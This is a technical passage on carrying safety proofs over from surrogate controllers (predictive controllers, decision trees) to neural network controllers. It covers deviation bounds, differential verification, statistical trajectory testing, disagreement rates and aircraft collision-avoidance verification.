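For the same converter, they examined a network that imitates an ordinary predictive controller that was designed without any tolerance for input errors. The worst-case deviation is 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts. Since there was no tolerance to compare this with, they proved stability by checking that the predictive controller's cost falls at every step when the network controls the converter.

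In timing experiments by Schwan and colleagues, the solution time grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons per layer. Unlike the size of a grid, it does not depend directly on the number of state variables. Exact search is therefore most useful for small networks that control plants with many state variables. In the larger test problems, however, computing the worst-case deviation took longer than checking stability directly.

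### The size and slope of the deviation

A constant deviation bound can show that the system stays near its goal, but not that it reaches the goal, because the bound allows the same error there as elsewhere. In the scalar example without disturbance, the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x). If |e(x)| ≤ 0.05, the state may settle as far as 0.1 from zero. But if |e(x)| ≤ 0.05|x|, the state shrinks by at least 45 percent at every step and converges to zero. To prove such a condition, the verifier needs the Lipschitz constant of the deviation near the goal, as well as e(0) = 0.

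Fabiani and Goulart (2022) use mixed-integer programming to compute the worst-case deviation and the deviation's Lipschitz constant. According to Schwan and colleagues, Fabiani and Goulart show that the loop reaches a neighbourhood of the goal if the worst-case deviation is below one threshold, and that it converges exponentially to the goal itself if both numbers are below further thresholds.

Schwan and colleagues tested these conditions on a double integrator, a simple model of a mass pushed along a line. The first result required a deviation below 0.1673, which sufficiently large networks achieved. The second required a deviation below 0.0010 with a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. No network achieved the smaller deviation, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too large. A network's output can oscillate closely around the controller's, so the deviation can be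 small but have steep slopes. Transferring a safety proof requires only a bound on the size of the deviation.

### Tracking the difference through the layers

Bound propagation takes less computation than exact search. It passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and over-approximates the possible values at each neuron. Applying it to each controller separately and subtracting the results gives a loose bound on the deviation, because the subtraction ignores that both controllers receive the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the example of 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1]. The separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1], although the true difference is at most 0.1 in magnitude.

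Even in the combined network, bound propagation loses the connection between the two networks at neurons whose input can be positive or negative. Paulsen and colleagues combined a network with an exact copy of itself and used two verifiers to try to prove that the difference is nearly zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly, which cannot refine its result, could not prove it.

*Differential verification* tracks the difference from the first layer onwards. ReluDiff pairs each neuron of one network with the corresponding neuron of the other and stores three intervals: the value in each network and the difference between the two. If a connection has weight W in the first network and W′ in the second, the difference it passes on is

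W′ · (difference so far) + (W′ − W) · (value in the first network).

In the ReluDiff paper's example, the first network computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ at one neuron, and the second has the rounded weights 2 and −2. For x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], the difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies in [0.5, 1.1]. The ReLU leaves this difference unchanged if both neurons are certainly active and makes it zero if both are certainly inactive. If either could be active or inactive, the difference after the ReLU lies in [0, 1.1], since a ReLU never moves two values further apart or reverses their order. At the output, ReluDiff bounds the difference by [−0.53, 6.81], while ReluVal, applied to the combined network, gives [−21.36, 19.13].

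If the result is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region and repeats the calculation on each part. It splits along the input that most affects the difference, which need not be the input that most affects either output.

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, improved the treatment of the ReLU. ReluDiff often replaces a difference by constant bounds at this point, whereas NeuroDiff uses linear bounds that still depend on the inputs. It also introduces new variables for the differences at selected neurons, so that errors can cancel in later layers. On a small network with rounded weights, each step tightened the bounds:

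| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, linear bounds only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Teuber and colleagues replaced the intervals with *zonotopes*, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If two values contain the same unknown, it can cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Their tool, VeryDiff, carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference, which starts at zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) later applied differential zonotopes to how a network responds to changes in its input. For real-valued outputs, a bound on how much the network's output can change between two states at most δ apart could replace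 L_π·δ in the grid bound.

### Speed-ups and their limits

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks by comparing each with a copy whose weights they had truncated from 32 to 16 bits. Forty-five were collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The other four classified images or human activities and had between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the two tools compared with it proved more than 413.

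ReluDiff's speed-up over ReluVal varied widely. For one property of the collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff checked 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours. For another group of 45 networks, ReluDiff was only 1.7 times faster. On the largest image network, ReluDiff proved 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could vary.

NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff. Teuber and colleagues report that VeryDiff's median speed-up for bounding output differences was above 10 in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 in the other. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets, its median speed-up over the general verifier α,β-CROWN was above 300. The gain disappears when the task is only to verify that the two networks pick the same class.

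These methods are hard to apply to distillation, mainly because they compare networks with a similar structure. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff require the same layer structure, and VeryDiff requires the same number of layers, although it can pad the narrower ones with zeros. A distilled tree has no neurons to pair, and a small network trained from scratch has weights unrelated to the original's. Even if added layers make the shapes match, the weight differences are about as large as the weights themselves, so tracking them helps little.

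To use differential verification, an engineer should therefore make the surrogate by pruning or rounding the network rather than training a new one. This makes the deviation easier to bound, but the surrogate may still be too large for a multi-step safety proof. For a small surrogate with a different structure, the practical options are running a general verifier on the combined network or using mixed-integer search.

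### Trees, leaf by leaf

For a decision tree with a constant output at each leaf, the verifier can again work leaf by leaf, as with the grid bound, and needs no combined function. Let a be the output of a leaf and B the box of states that belong to it. A network verifier computes a lower bound p and an upper bound q on the network's output over B. On this leaf, the deviation is then at most

max(q − a, a − p).

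The largest such value over all leaves bounds the deviation for the whole tree. Neighbouring boxes both include their shared edges, so the boxes cover every state, whichever leaf the tree assigns it to.

On the leaf [0.25, 0.5], the eight-leaf tree from the grid calculation returns −0.2625, while the output of the network −0.7x + 0.05 sin(10x) runs from −0.145 down to −0.398. These endpoints are 0.117 and 0.135 away from the tree's output, so the bound for this leaf is 0.135. No other leaf has a larger bound. The grid calculation gave 0.2 for the same tree and network, and the tree's budget is about 0.31.

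A tree with ℓ leaves requires ℓ such calculations, which can run in parallel. If the verifier's bounds on a leaf are too loose, it can split the box and keep the same value a. But splitting cannot remove the deviation caused by using a constant. On the leaf above, the network's output varies by 0.253, so any constant differs from it by at least 0.126 somewhere in the box. Only more leaves, or a linear formula at each leaf, can reduce this deviation. With a linear formula, the verifier bounds the difference between the network's output and the formula over the box.

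Separate bounds also allow a more precise safety proof, since some leaves tolerate more deviation than others. The tree's proof allows a deviation of 0.3125 on [0.75, 1] and 0.6875 on [0, 0.25], where the plant is far from its limits. The verifier can check each leaf against its own allowed deviation, so a poor fit near the centre need not invalidate the proof.

### Testing whole trajectories

When exact search and bound propagation take too long, random tests can show that the deviation rarely exceeds the budget. Hertneck and colleagues use such tests for a network that imitates a predictive controller designed to tolerate input errors up to η. The network controls a chemical reactor whose state variables are temperature and concentration. Its input is the coolant flow, which can range from 0 to 2, and they set η to 0.0051, about 0.25% of this range.

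The predictive controller plans 180 steps ahead. Because its design uses incremental stability, the margin it keeps from the limits levels off. The margin reaches about 27 percent of the permitted range at the end of the plan and would approach 50 percent if the plan were unlimited in length. Hertneck and colleagues note that an earlier design based on Lipschitz constants would tolerate an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ here, which would make training impossible.

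After training a network on 1.6 million samples, they test it as follows:

1. They draw a starting state at random from those for which the predictive controller has a solution.
2. They let the network control the simulated plant until it reaches a small set around the goal, where a simple linear controller with its own stability proof can take over.
3. They compute the predictive controller's output at every state along the way. The trajectory passes if the two outputs never differ by more than η.

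A trajectory that passes is safe because the network behaved like the predictive controller with an input error that the controller tolerates, but one that fails may still be safe.

The test counts trajectories rather than single states because the statistics require independent samples. Trajectories from independent starting states meet this requirement, but successive states of one trajectory depend on each other. The trajectories also follow the network's own control, so the test compares the controllers on states the network reaches and not only on states the surrogate reaches.

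Let μ be the unknown probability that a random trajectory passes, and μ̂ the share that passed among p trajectories. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far apart these numbers are likely to be:

probability that |μ̂ − μ| ≥ s is at most 2·exp(−2ps²).

For 99 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.01, so s = √(ln 200 / (2p)). Hertneck and colleagues ran 34,980 trajectories, which gives s = 0.0087, and 99.87 percent of them passed. Subtracting s leaves 99 percent, so they conclude with 99 percent confidence that the network is stable and respects the limits from at least 99 percent of random starting states.

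This argument has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of trajectories, but the procedure adds more and checks again whenever the bound is too low, which gives it another chance to pass by luck. An engineer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 1 percent error among the checks. With ten planned checks, the same data would guarantee 98.8 percent instead of 99.

The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. Schwan and colleagues cite this figure as the time needed for verification, but it also includes generating the training data and training the network. The network computes its output in 3 milliseconds, compared with 710 milliseconds for the predictive controller.

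A grid bound would probably not have worked for this network, even with the 1.6 million training states as the grid. The linear controller used near the goal has a Lipschitz constant of about 112, and some states are 0.00018 from the nearest training state. If the predictive controller is similarly steep nearby, its Lipschitz term in the bound would alone be about 0.02, almost four times η.

### How many trajectories are enough

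Hoeffding's inequality requires many more trajectories than necessary when failures are rare. Suppose that every trajectory passes and the engineer wants to show, with 99 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent would fail. Setting s = 0.01 gives

p ≥ ln(200) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 26,491.6,

so the test needs 26,492 trajectories. An exact calculation is much cheaper. If at least 1 percent of trajectories fail, the probability that p independent trajectories all pass is at most 0.99^p. This falls below 1 percent when

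p ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2,

so 459 trajectories are enough. Hoeffding's inequality is so much weaker here because it uses the same s for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where the results vary most. The two-sided version also guards against underestimating the network's success, which a safety argument does not need.

An exact binomial calculation can also bound the failure rate when some trajectories fail. About 45 of the 34,980 reactor trajectories failed. If the engineers had chosen the number of trajectories in advance, the calculation would have shown that fewer than 0.2 percent fail, rather than fewer than 1 percent.

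Showing a lower failure rate takes more trajectories, roughly in inverse proportion to the rate. Showing a rate below 0.01 percent takes 46,050 trajectories without a failure, and below one in a million takes about 4.6 million. Unlike a grid, the test needs the same number of trajectories for twelve state variables as for one.

### What a statistical bound covers

The percentage applies only to the distribution from which the starting states are drawn. Suppose that, in the scalar example, a network equals the surrogate on [−1, 0.99] and returns 0 above 0.99. If the starting states are uniformly random in [−1, 1], only 0.5 percent of trajectories fail, and a test with 459 trajectories has a 10 percent chance of finding no failures. The conclusion that fewer than 1 percent fail would be correct, but a plant that starts at 0.995 every morning would fail every time, because it moves to 1.194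 in one step.

Disturbances raise the same issue. Hertneck and colleagues test a plant without disturbances, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. When there are disturbances, the test must also sample them at random, and the result no longer covers the worst sequence of disturbances. The surrogate's proof covered that sequence, so the transfer also weakens the guarantee in this respect.

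In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use random tests of this kind without a surrogate. For each run, they draw a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, run the network for a fixed number of steps and check whether it violates a limit. If no run does, they conclude with 99 percent confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1 percent. If a run fails, they add it to the training data, retrain the network and restart the test from scratch. They applied this to a cart-pole and to a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and enlarged the region of starting states until training no longer produced a network that passed.

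The regions they obtained were 6 times as large as the region certified for a linear controller on the cart-pole and 224 times as large on the quadrotor. These factors compare a statistical guarantee with a mathematical one, so part of the gain comes from the weaker guarantee. Repeated retraining also lowers the overall confidence level unless the engineer makes each test stricter, because every unsafe network tested has up to a 1 percent chance of passing, and these chances add up over many rounds.

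*Conformal prediction* bounds the size of the deviation instead of counting failures. Geng and colleagues used it by taking the 58th smallest of 60 sampled differences as the bound. A new random start is equally likely to have any of the 61 possible ranks among the samples, so its difference is no larger than the 58th with probability at least 58/61, or 95 percent. This needs few samples, but the 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 60 one might have drawn. In about 5 percent of those sets, the bound covers less than 90 percent of starting states. For high confidence in the particular set drawn, the engineer can use the binomial calculation again. With 99 percent confidence, the largest difference in 459 random trajectories covers at least 99 percent of starting states.

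## Discrete actions, where disagreement replaces distance

Many controllers, such as those for CartPole, choose from a short list of actions instead of returning a number. The deviation between such a network and its surrogate is zero when they choose the same action and the difference between the two actions when they do not, so it cannot be small without being zero.

Suppose the scalar plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, accepts only the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A surrogate that returns −0.5 above x = 0.5, 0.5 below x = −0.5 and 0 in between keeps [−1, 1] invariant. In the worst case, x = 1, the next state is at most 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves a deviation budget of 0.2. But different inputs differ by at least 0.5, so a network that switches at 0.55 instead of 0.5 fails the test. That network is still safe, because from x = 0.55 it moves the plant to at most 0.76. If the actions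 are labels such as "left" and "up", the distance between them depends only on how the engineer numbers them.

### Running both controllers until they disagree

An engineer can instead count how often the controllers disagree. Imagine two copies of the plant that start in the same random state and receive the same random disturbances. The network controls one copy and the surrogate the other. As long as the controllers choose the same actions, the copies are in the same state. If they agree for all H steps of a run, either both copies fail or neither does. The network's copy can therefore fail only if the surrogate's copy fails or the controllers disagree at some step:

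P(network fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + P(at least one disagreement).

Let ε now be the *disagreement rate*, the probability of a disagreement at a single step, averaged over the H steps. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single steps, so

P(network fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + H·ε.

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) uses the same sum to show that an imitator agrees with its teacher for T steps with probability at least 1 − Tε.

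The engineer must measure ε on complete runs from the intended starting states, with either the network or the surrogate in control throughout. Both choices are valid because the two controllers visit the same states until they first disagree. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the probability of at least one disagreement is the same on either controller's trajectories, even if the controllers choose their actions at random. The trajectories separate after the first disagreement, so the two values of ε can differ, and the engineer may use the smaller one. VIPER's training data would not qualify, because they mix runs of the network with runs of several different trees.

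On the surrogate's trajectories, the faulty network with the sliver between 0.19 and 0.2 disagrees with the surrogate in fewer than one step in a thousand. If the starting states follow the surrogate's long-run distribution, the network's failure probability over 200 steps is therefore at most 20 percent. Because of the factor H, the bound grows with the number of steps and reaches 100 percent after 1,000.

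The better-known bound in imitation learning has a factor of T². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator with error rate ε on its teacher's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps, because one early mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. The second factor of T counts these later mistakes. A crash counts only once per run, so the safety bound needs only one factor of the run length, H. That factor is unavoidable in general, because if every disagreement causes a crash and no run contains more than one disagreement, the probability of a crash caused by disagreement is exactly H·ε.

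### A bound of 4.2

Farooq and Iqbal apply this bound to five drones that search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right, and it exchanges short messages with nearby drones. Each drone has its own tree with about 1,800 branching nodes. For these trees, the model checker PRISM, which calculates the probabilities of events in random processes, gives a collision probability of 0.3 percent per episode, below the permitted limit of 1 percent.

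The trees agree with the networks in 97.9 percent of cases, so ε = 0.021 and the bound on the networks' collision probability is

0.003 + 200 · 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

Since every probability is at most 1, this guarantee excludes nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal themselves call it vacuous.

To keep the bound below 1 percent, the disagreement rate would have to satisfy

ε ≤ (0.01 − 0.003)/200 = 0.000035,

or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. This is 600 times lower than the measured rate. Larger trees hardly help. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of nodes, but lowered the disagreement rate only from 2.1 to 1.7 percent. It would also take more data to confirm such a low rate. Farooq and Iqbal measured agreement on 20,000 cases. Even if these were independent and contained no disagreement at all, they would show only that the rate is below 0.00023, with 99 percent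 confidence.

The bound counts every disagreement separately, although several may occur in the same episode. An engineer can get a tighter bound by measuring the share of episodes with at least one disagreement, but that would not be enough here. If 2.1 percent of all steps contain a disagreement and all episodes are equally long, at least 2.1 percent of episodes contain one, and the limit leaves room for only 0.7 percent.

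The 0.3 percent is an estimate. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal compute a collision probability for each pair of drones and add up the results. In each calculation, they model the other drones as random processes, using probabilities estimated from 1,000 recorded episodes. Even if the trees and networks agreed perfectly, the figure that transferred to the networks would therefore be an estimate, not a proven bound.

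Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the values computed for the trees (all in percent):

| Property | Trees, computed | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Minimum separation kept | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4 | 86.1 |
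| All targets captured | 43.8 | 48.2 |

On the three safety properties at the top, the networks and the trees differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the networks did better in every row. These results are good evidence about the networks, but that evidence does not depend on the trees. A collision rate of 0.2 percent in 10,000 independent episodes shows, with 99 percent confidence, that the networks' collision probability is below 0.4 percent for random starting positions.

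### One rate for the whole team

Farooq and Iqbal measured agreement for each drone separately, but the two copies of the system diverge as soon as any one of the five drones acts differently. If each drone disagrees with its tree in 2.1 percent of steps, the share of steps in which at least one drone disagrees ranges from 2.1 percent, if all five always disagree together, to 10.5 percent, if no two ever disagree in the same step. Without data on this overlap, the engineer has to multiply the per-drone rate by five. The bound then rises from 4.2 to 21, and the rate needed for a useful bound falls to 0.000007 per drone.

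The published bound has no factor for the number of drones, so it is correct only if ε is the rate at which the team's joint action differs. A per-drone rate would need that factor even for a collision between two particular drones, because the other three influence them through their positions and messages. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) analyses imitators that learn the joint action directly, and their error rate does not need the factor.

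### Where the disagreements lie

The networks were much safer in simulation than the bound of 4.2 could show, perhaps because of where the disagreements occurred. Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7 percent occurred in states where another drone was within a distance of 2, while 68 percent occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range. They think this is why the safety results match more closely than the results for capturing targets.

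The scalar plant shows that the disagreement rate alone is a poor guide to safety. A network that returns 0 up to |x| = 0.75 and matches the surrogate elsewhere disagrees with it on a quarter of the interval [−1, 1]. It is still safe, because returning 0 takes |x| to at most 1.2 · 0.75 + 0.1 = 1. The network in the discussion of random tests, which differs from the surrogate only by returning 0 above x = 0.99, disagrees on half a percent of the interval but fails from every state there.

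A theorem by Ross and colleagues takes the consequences of a disagreement into account. Suppose the network chooses one action and the surrogate controls the plant from then on. Let u be the largest amount by which such an action can raise the probability of failure, compared with the surrogate's own choice. Then

P(network fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + u·H·ε,

where ε is now the rate on the network's trajectories. The proof postpones the switch from network to surrogate one step at a time, as in the derivation of the tube under incremental stability. Each postponement changes the failure probability only if the controllers disagree at that step, and then raises it by at most u. If the surrogate can recover from any single wrong action, u is small. Foster and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for rewards the recoverability parameter.

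A single fatal state makes u equal to 1, so it is better to use a separate value u(x) for each state and average it over the disagreements. Suppose that, for the drones, u(x) is 1 when another drone is within a distance of 2 and 0 otherwise. The extra term is then 200 · 0.021 · 0.07 ≈ 0.29, or about 1.5 after multiplying by five for the team. Even under this favourable assumption, the bound is far above 1 percent. The assumption would also need a proof, since a wrong move far from any other drone may start a course that the trees fail to correct. A model checker can supply the values of u(x) by computing the surrogate's failure probability from every state and comparing the states that different actions lead to.

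### Letting the verifier choose

For a worst-case guarantee, the verifier can find, for each region of states, the set A of all actions that the network could take somewhere in that region. It then proves that the plant stays safe whichever action from A occurs at each step. This covers the network's actual behaviour, so the proof applies to the network without any disagreement rate. In the invariance theorem, A replaces the interval of outputs from κ(x) − ε to κ(x) + ε.

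A network with discrete actions usually computes a score for each action and takes the one with the highest score. To rule out an action, a verifier has to show that at every state in the region, some other action scores higher. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The robot can't choose "forward" if at least one of "left" and "right" scores higher than "forward" at every state in the region.

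For a distilled tree, the verifier can do this leaf by leaf. If it rules out every action except the tree's own, the leaf stays as it is. Otherwise, the verifier adds the actions it could not rule out. In the scalar example, the network that switches at 0.55 can return both 0 and −0.5 on the leaf from 0.5 to 1. If both actions are allowed on the whole leaf, the proof fails, because u = 0 can take the plant from 1 to as much as 1.3. The proof succeeds if the leaf is split at 0.6. Below 0.6 both actions are possible, but the next state is at most 0.82, and above 0.6 only −0.5 is possible. The proof then covers this network, which is safe but was excluded by the deviation budget.

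Replacing the free choice with a random one would not give a proof. Farooq and Iqbal's model similarly executes a random action instead of the tree's in about 6 percent of cases for an average leaf, which raises the computed collision probability only from 0.25 to 0.3 percent. But a real network may take the same harmful action every time it reaches a certain state.

If the plant has few enough states, the verifier can avoid both the surrogate and the free choice. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that queries the controller, a language model, for its action in every reachable state and passes the resulting process to a model checker. The result is exact for the modelled plant.

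### Free choice in aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses free choice to verify networks that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks replace a large lookup table and need about a thousandth of its storage. They choose among nine advisories, such as "do not climb", based on the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory.

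Katz and colleagues use the network itself to divide the state space into cells, without distilling a tree. Their program starts with one cell that covers all states and uses the verifier ReluVal to find the advisories that the network could give there. If there is more than one, it splits the cell and repeats the check, down to a minimum size. To save time, it first evaluates the network at the cell's corners, since different advisories there already show that it must split the cell. The program took 11 minutes on the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

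The program then bounds the probability that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The accelerations of both aircraft are random, with a finite number of outcomes i that have probabilities p_i. For each cell c, the program computes

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ_i p_i · max P(c′),

where the inner maximum is over all cells c′ that the aircraft could reach from c under outcome i. The program therefore assumes the worst advisory that the network could give in the cell and the worst cell that could follow.

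At first the result was useless. In a simplified version, where the other aircraft descends at a fixed rate of 90 feet per second, the bound 40 seconds before the encounter was 1. The program then also split cells wherever the possible next cells had very different collision probabilities, and finally wherever the possible advisories did:

| Cells split according to | Number of cells | Bound |
|---|---|---|
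| Advisories only | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Next cells that differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Next cells that differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| The same, and advisories that differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

Most of the improvement came from treating the aircraft's motion more precisely. The remaining free choice between advisories had little effect, probably because the first round of splitting had already confined it to small cells.

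The computation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound is 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight, and 0.0605 for the worst starting state 40 seconds before the encounter. Some of this is real risk in the model, which assumes that after an alert the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. The networks update their advice once per second, so an encounter lasts 40 steps. For the H·ε bound to be as low as 0.0605, the network could disagree with the lookup table in at most 0.15 percent of steps, even if the table never failed.

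The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so Katz and colleagues recommend the method for controllers that read a few physical quantities rather than camera images.

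## When the transferred guarantee is empty

Farooq and Iqbal's bound of 4.2 on a collision probability is correct but excludes nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1. The other ways of transferring a proof can end just as badly, with the verifier returning an empty set or finding no proof.

### What counts as empty

A transferred guarantee is *empty* if it does not establish safety for any of the starting states in question, or if it bounds a probability by 1 or more. Each form of the argument has its own way of becoming empty:

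| Form of the argument | The guarantee is empty when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set | the safe set contains no robust invariant set under the inflated disturbance | scalar plant, ε above 0.4 |
| Constant tube | the tube is wider than the safe set | scalar plant, ε above 0.5 |
| Reachable sets | the inflated reachable set contains an unsafe state, although neither controller can reach one | scalar plant, ε = 0.45, step 4 |
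| Actuator limits | ε exceeds half the actuator's range | inputs from −0.8 to 0.8, ε above 0.8 |
| Probability | the bound is 1 or more | 200 steps, disagreement in 0.5 percent of them |

A tube can be too wide to be useful even when it fits inside the safe set, because the surrogate's state must stay within a safe set shrunk to leave room for the tube. At ε = 0.45 the shrunken set is [−0.1, 0.1], but the plant's disturbance can push the state of the surrogate's loop anywhere in [−0.2, 0.2].

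The reachable-set example shows how little we can learn about the network from an empty guarantee. The network −1.15x differs from the surrogate −0.7x by at most 0.45 on [−1, 1]. Starting from zero, the network's loop stays within about 0.11 of zero and the surrogate's within 0.2, but the inflated reachable set extends to 1.03 at the fourth step.

In the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues, the feed concentration must lie between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre. With ε = 0.25, the verified controller could use only 1.25, the constant feed that holds the reactor at its target. With any larger ε, it would have no permitted input. A deviation bound above 0.5 would give no information about the network, since any two controllers that respect these limits differ by at most 0.5.

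### Three causes

The network may actually differ too much from the surrogate for the proof to transfer. For example, a network that always returns 0 differs from the surrogate −0.7x by 0.7 at the edges of [−1, 1], and from there the plant leaves the safe set in one step. This network is unsafe, so a better calculation would not make the proof transfer.

The guarantee can also be empty because the bound on the deviation is loose, even when the network is close to the surrogate. The network −0.7x + 0.05 sin(10x) never deviates from its surrogate by more than 0.05. But if a verifier compares the controllers at only six states and uses a crude Lipschitz bound of 120 for the network, it gets a deviation bound of 0.05 + 120.7/6 ≈ 20, which is fifty times the budget. The reactor's bound of 0.05 is also loose, since the largest difference in the tests was 0.00086, but the budget there was large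 enough to allow it. A tighter bound would solve the problem, but a large Lipschitz constant makes one harder to obtain. *Cocktail* (2021), which distils several controllers into one student network and encloses the student in a polynomial with an error margin, predicts the same difficulty for the reachability tool Verisig but does not test it.

Finally, the argument can be too conservative even if the deviation bound is exact, because the invariance theorem uses only the size of the deviation and assumes that it always acts in the most harmful direction. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, discuss this for networks that imitate a predictive controller. An adversarially chosen error only slightly above their threshold for reaching a neighbourhood of the goal could prevent convergence, so no better threshold exists for deviations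 in general. But a trained network's errors are not chosen adversarially, and Fabiani and Goulart point out that networks that do not meet their conditions can still behave well, as some did in their test with coupled oscillators.

Such losses can also accumulate over time. One condition in the proof by Alsmeier and colleagues divides the permitted thrust error by 1.05 for each additional step the drone's controller plans ahead. All else being equal, planning 60 steps ahead instead of 30 would cut the permitted error to less than a quarter.

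### Counting the same error twice

A decision tree for the scalar plant shows exactly where the loss occurs. Suppose the network is −0.7x, and the tree divides [−1, 1] into m equal leaves. On each leaf, the tree returns −0.7c, where c is the leaf's centre. Write the state as x = c + d, where d is the position within the leaf and |d| ≤ 1/m. The tree's closed loop is then

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7c + w = 0.5x + 0.7d + w.

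The worst case is x = 1 with d = 1/m and w = 0.1, so the tree keeps [−1, 1] invariant if

0.6 + 0.7/m ≤ 1.

Two leaves are enough for this. The deviation is −0.7x + 0.7c = −0.7d, and its largest size is exactly 0.7/m. Adding it to the disturbance gives a stricter condition,

0.6 + 1.4/m ≤ 1,

which requires four leaves. The network itself needs only 0.6 ≤ 1.

| Leaves | Largest next state, tree alone | Largest next state, inflated disturbance | Largest deviation | Budget |
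|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

When the network replaces the tree, the deviation −0.7d cancels the term 0.7d and leaves x⁺ = 0.5x + w. The inflated disturbance accounts for the deviation's size but not its dependence on d, so the calculation adds another 0.7/m where the network would subtract it.

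With two leaves, the tree returns either −0.35 or 0.35, and the network can deviate from it by up to 0.35. The proof must therefore cover a network that cancels the tree's correction completely and lets the state grow by a fifth at every step. With three leaves, some of the correction remains, but the safe set still contains no invariant set. Checking each leaf against its own allowed deviation does not help, because the deviation reaches 0.7/m on every leaf, including the outermost ones, where the proof has the smallest margin.

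With one state variable, the tree needs only two additional leaves. But if each of four state variables needed four intervals instead of two, the tree would have 256 leaves instead of 16.

A linear formula at each leaf avoids the problem. With the formula −0.7x, a single leaf is enough and the deviation is zero. The verifier can also keep the constant leaves and record the sign of the deviation. On [0.5, 1], the two-leaf tree returns −0.35 and the deviation lies between −0.35 and 0, so it can only strengthen the correction. The largest next state from this interval is 1.2 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.95. The largest from [0, 0.5] is 0.6 − 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the negative half is symmetric, so the proof succeeds with two leaves. However, adding the tree's output to signed bounds on the deviation gives bounds on the network's output, and the proof can use those bounds without the tree.

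### A diagnostic procedure

An engineer can narrow down the cause by computing three numbers:

1. **The budget ε\*.** The verifier repeats the surrogate's safety proof with different values of ε and finds the largest one for which it succeeds.
2. **A lower bound on the largest deviation.** A program searches the region for a state where the two controllers differ as much as possible, for example by sampling states and then improving the best ones step by step. The difference at the state it finds is a lower bound.
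3. **A certified upper bound on the deviation.** This comes from a grid with Lipschitz constants, bound propagation or exact search.

If the upper bound is at most ε\*, the proof transfers. If the lower bound exceeds ε\*, tightening the upper bound cannot help, and the engineer must change the surrogate or the method. If ε\* lies between the two bounds, the engineer should refine the upper bound. The search comes first because it usually takes much less compute than the certified bound and may show that computing the certified bound is pointless.

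Bisection finds the budget efficiently and without involving the network. The search starts with the interval from ε = 0, where the proof must succeed or there is nothing to transfer, to the width of the actuator's range, the largest value worth considering. The verifier tests the midpoint, keeps the upper half if the proof succeeds or the lower half if it fails, and repeats. For the four-leaf tree and inputs from −0.8 to 0.8, it tests 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and the last value is the exact budget.

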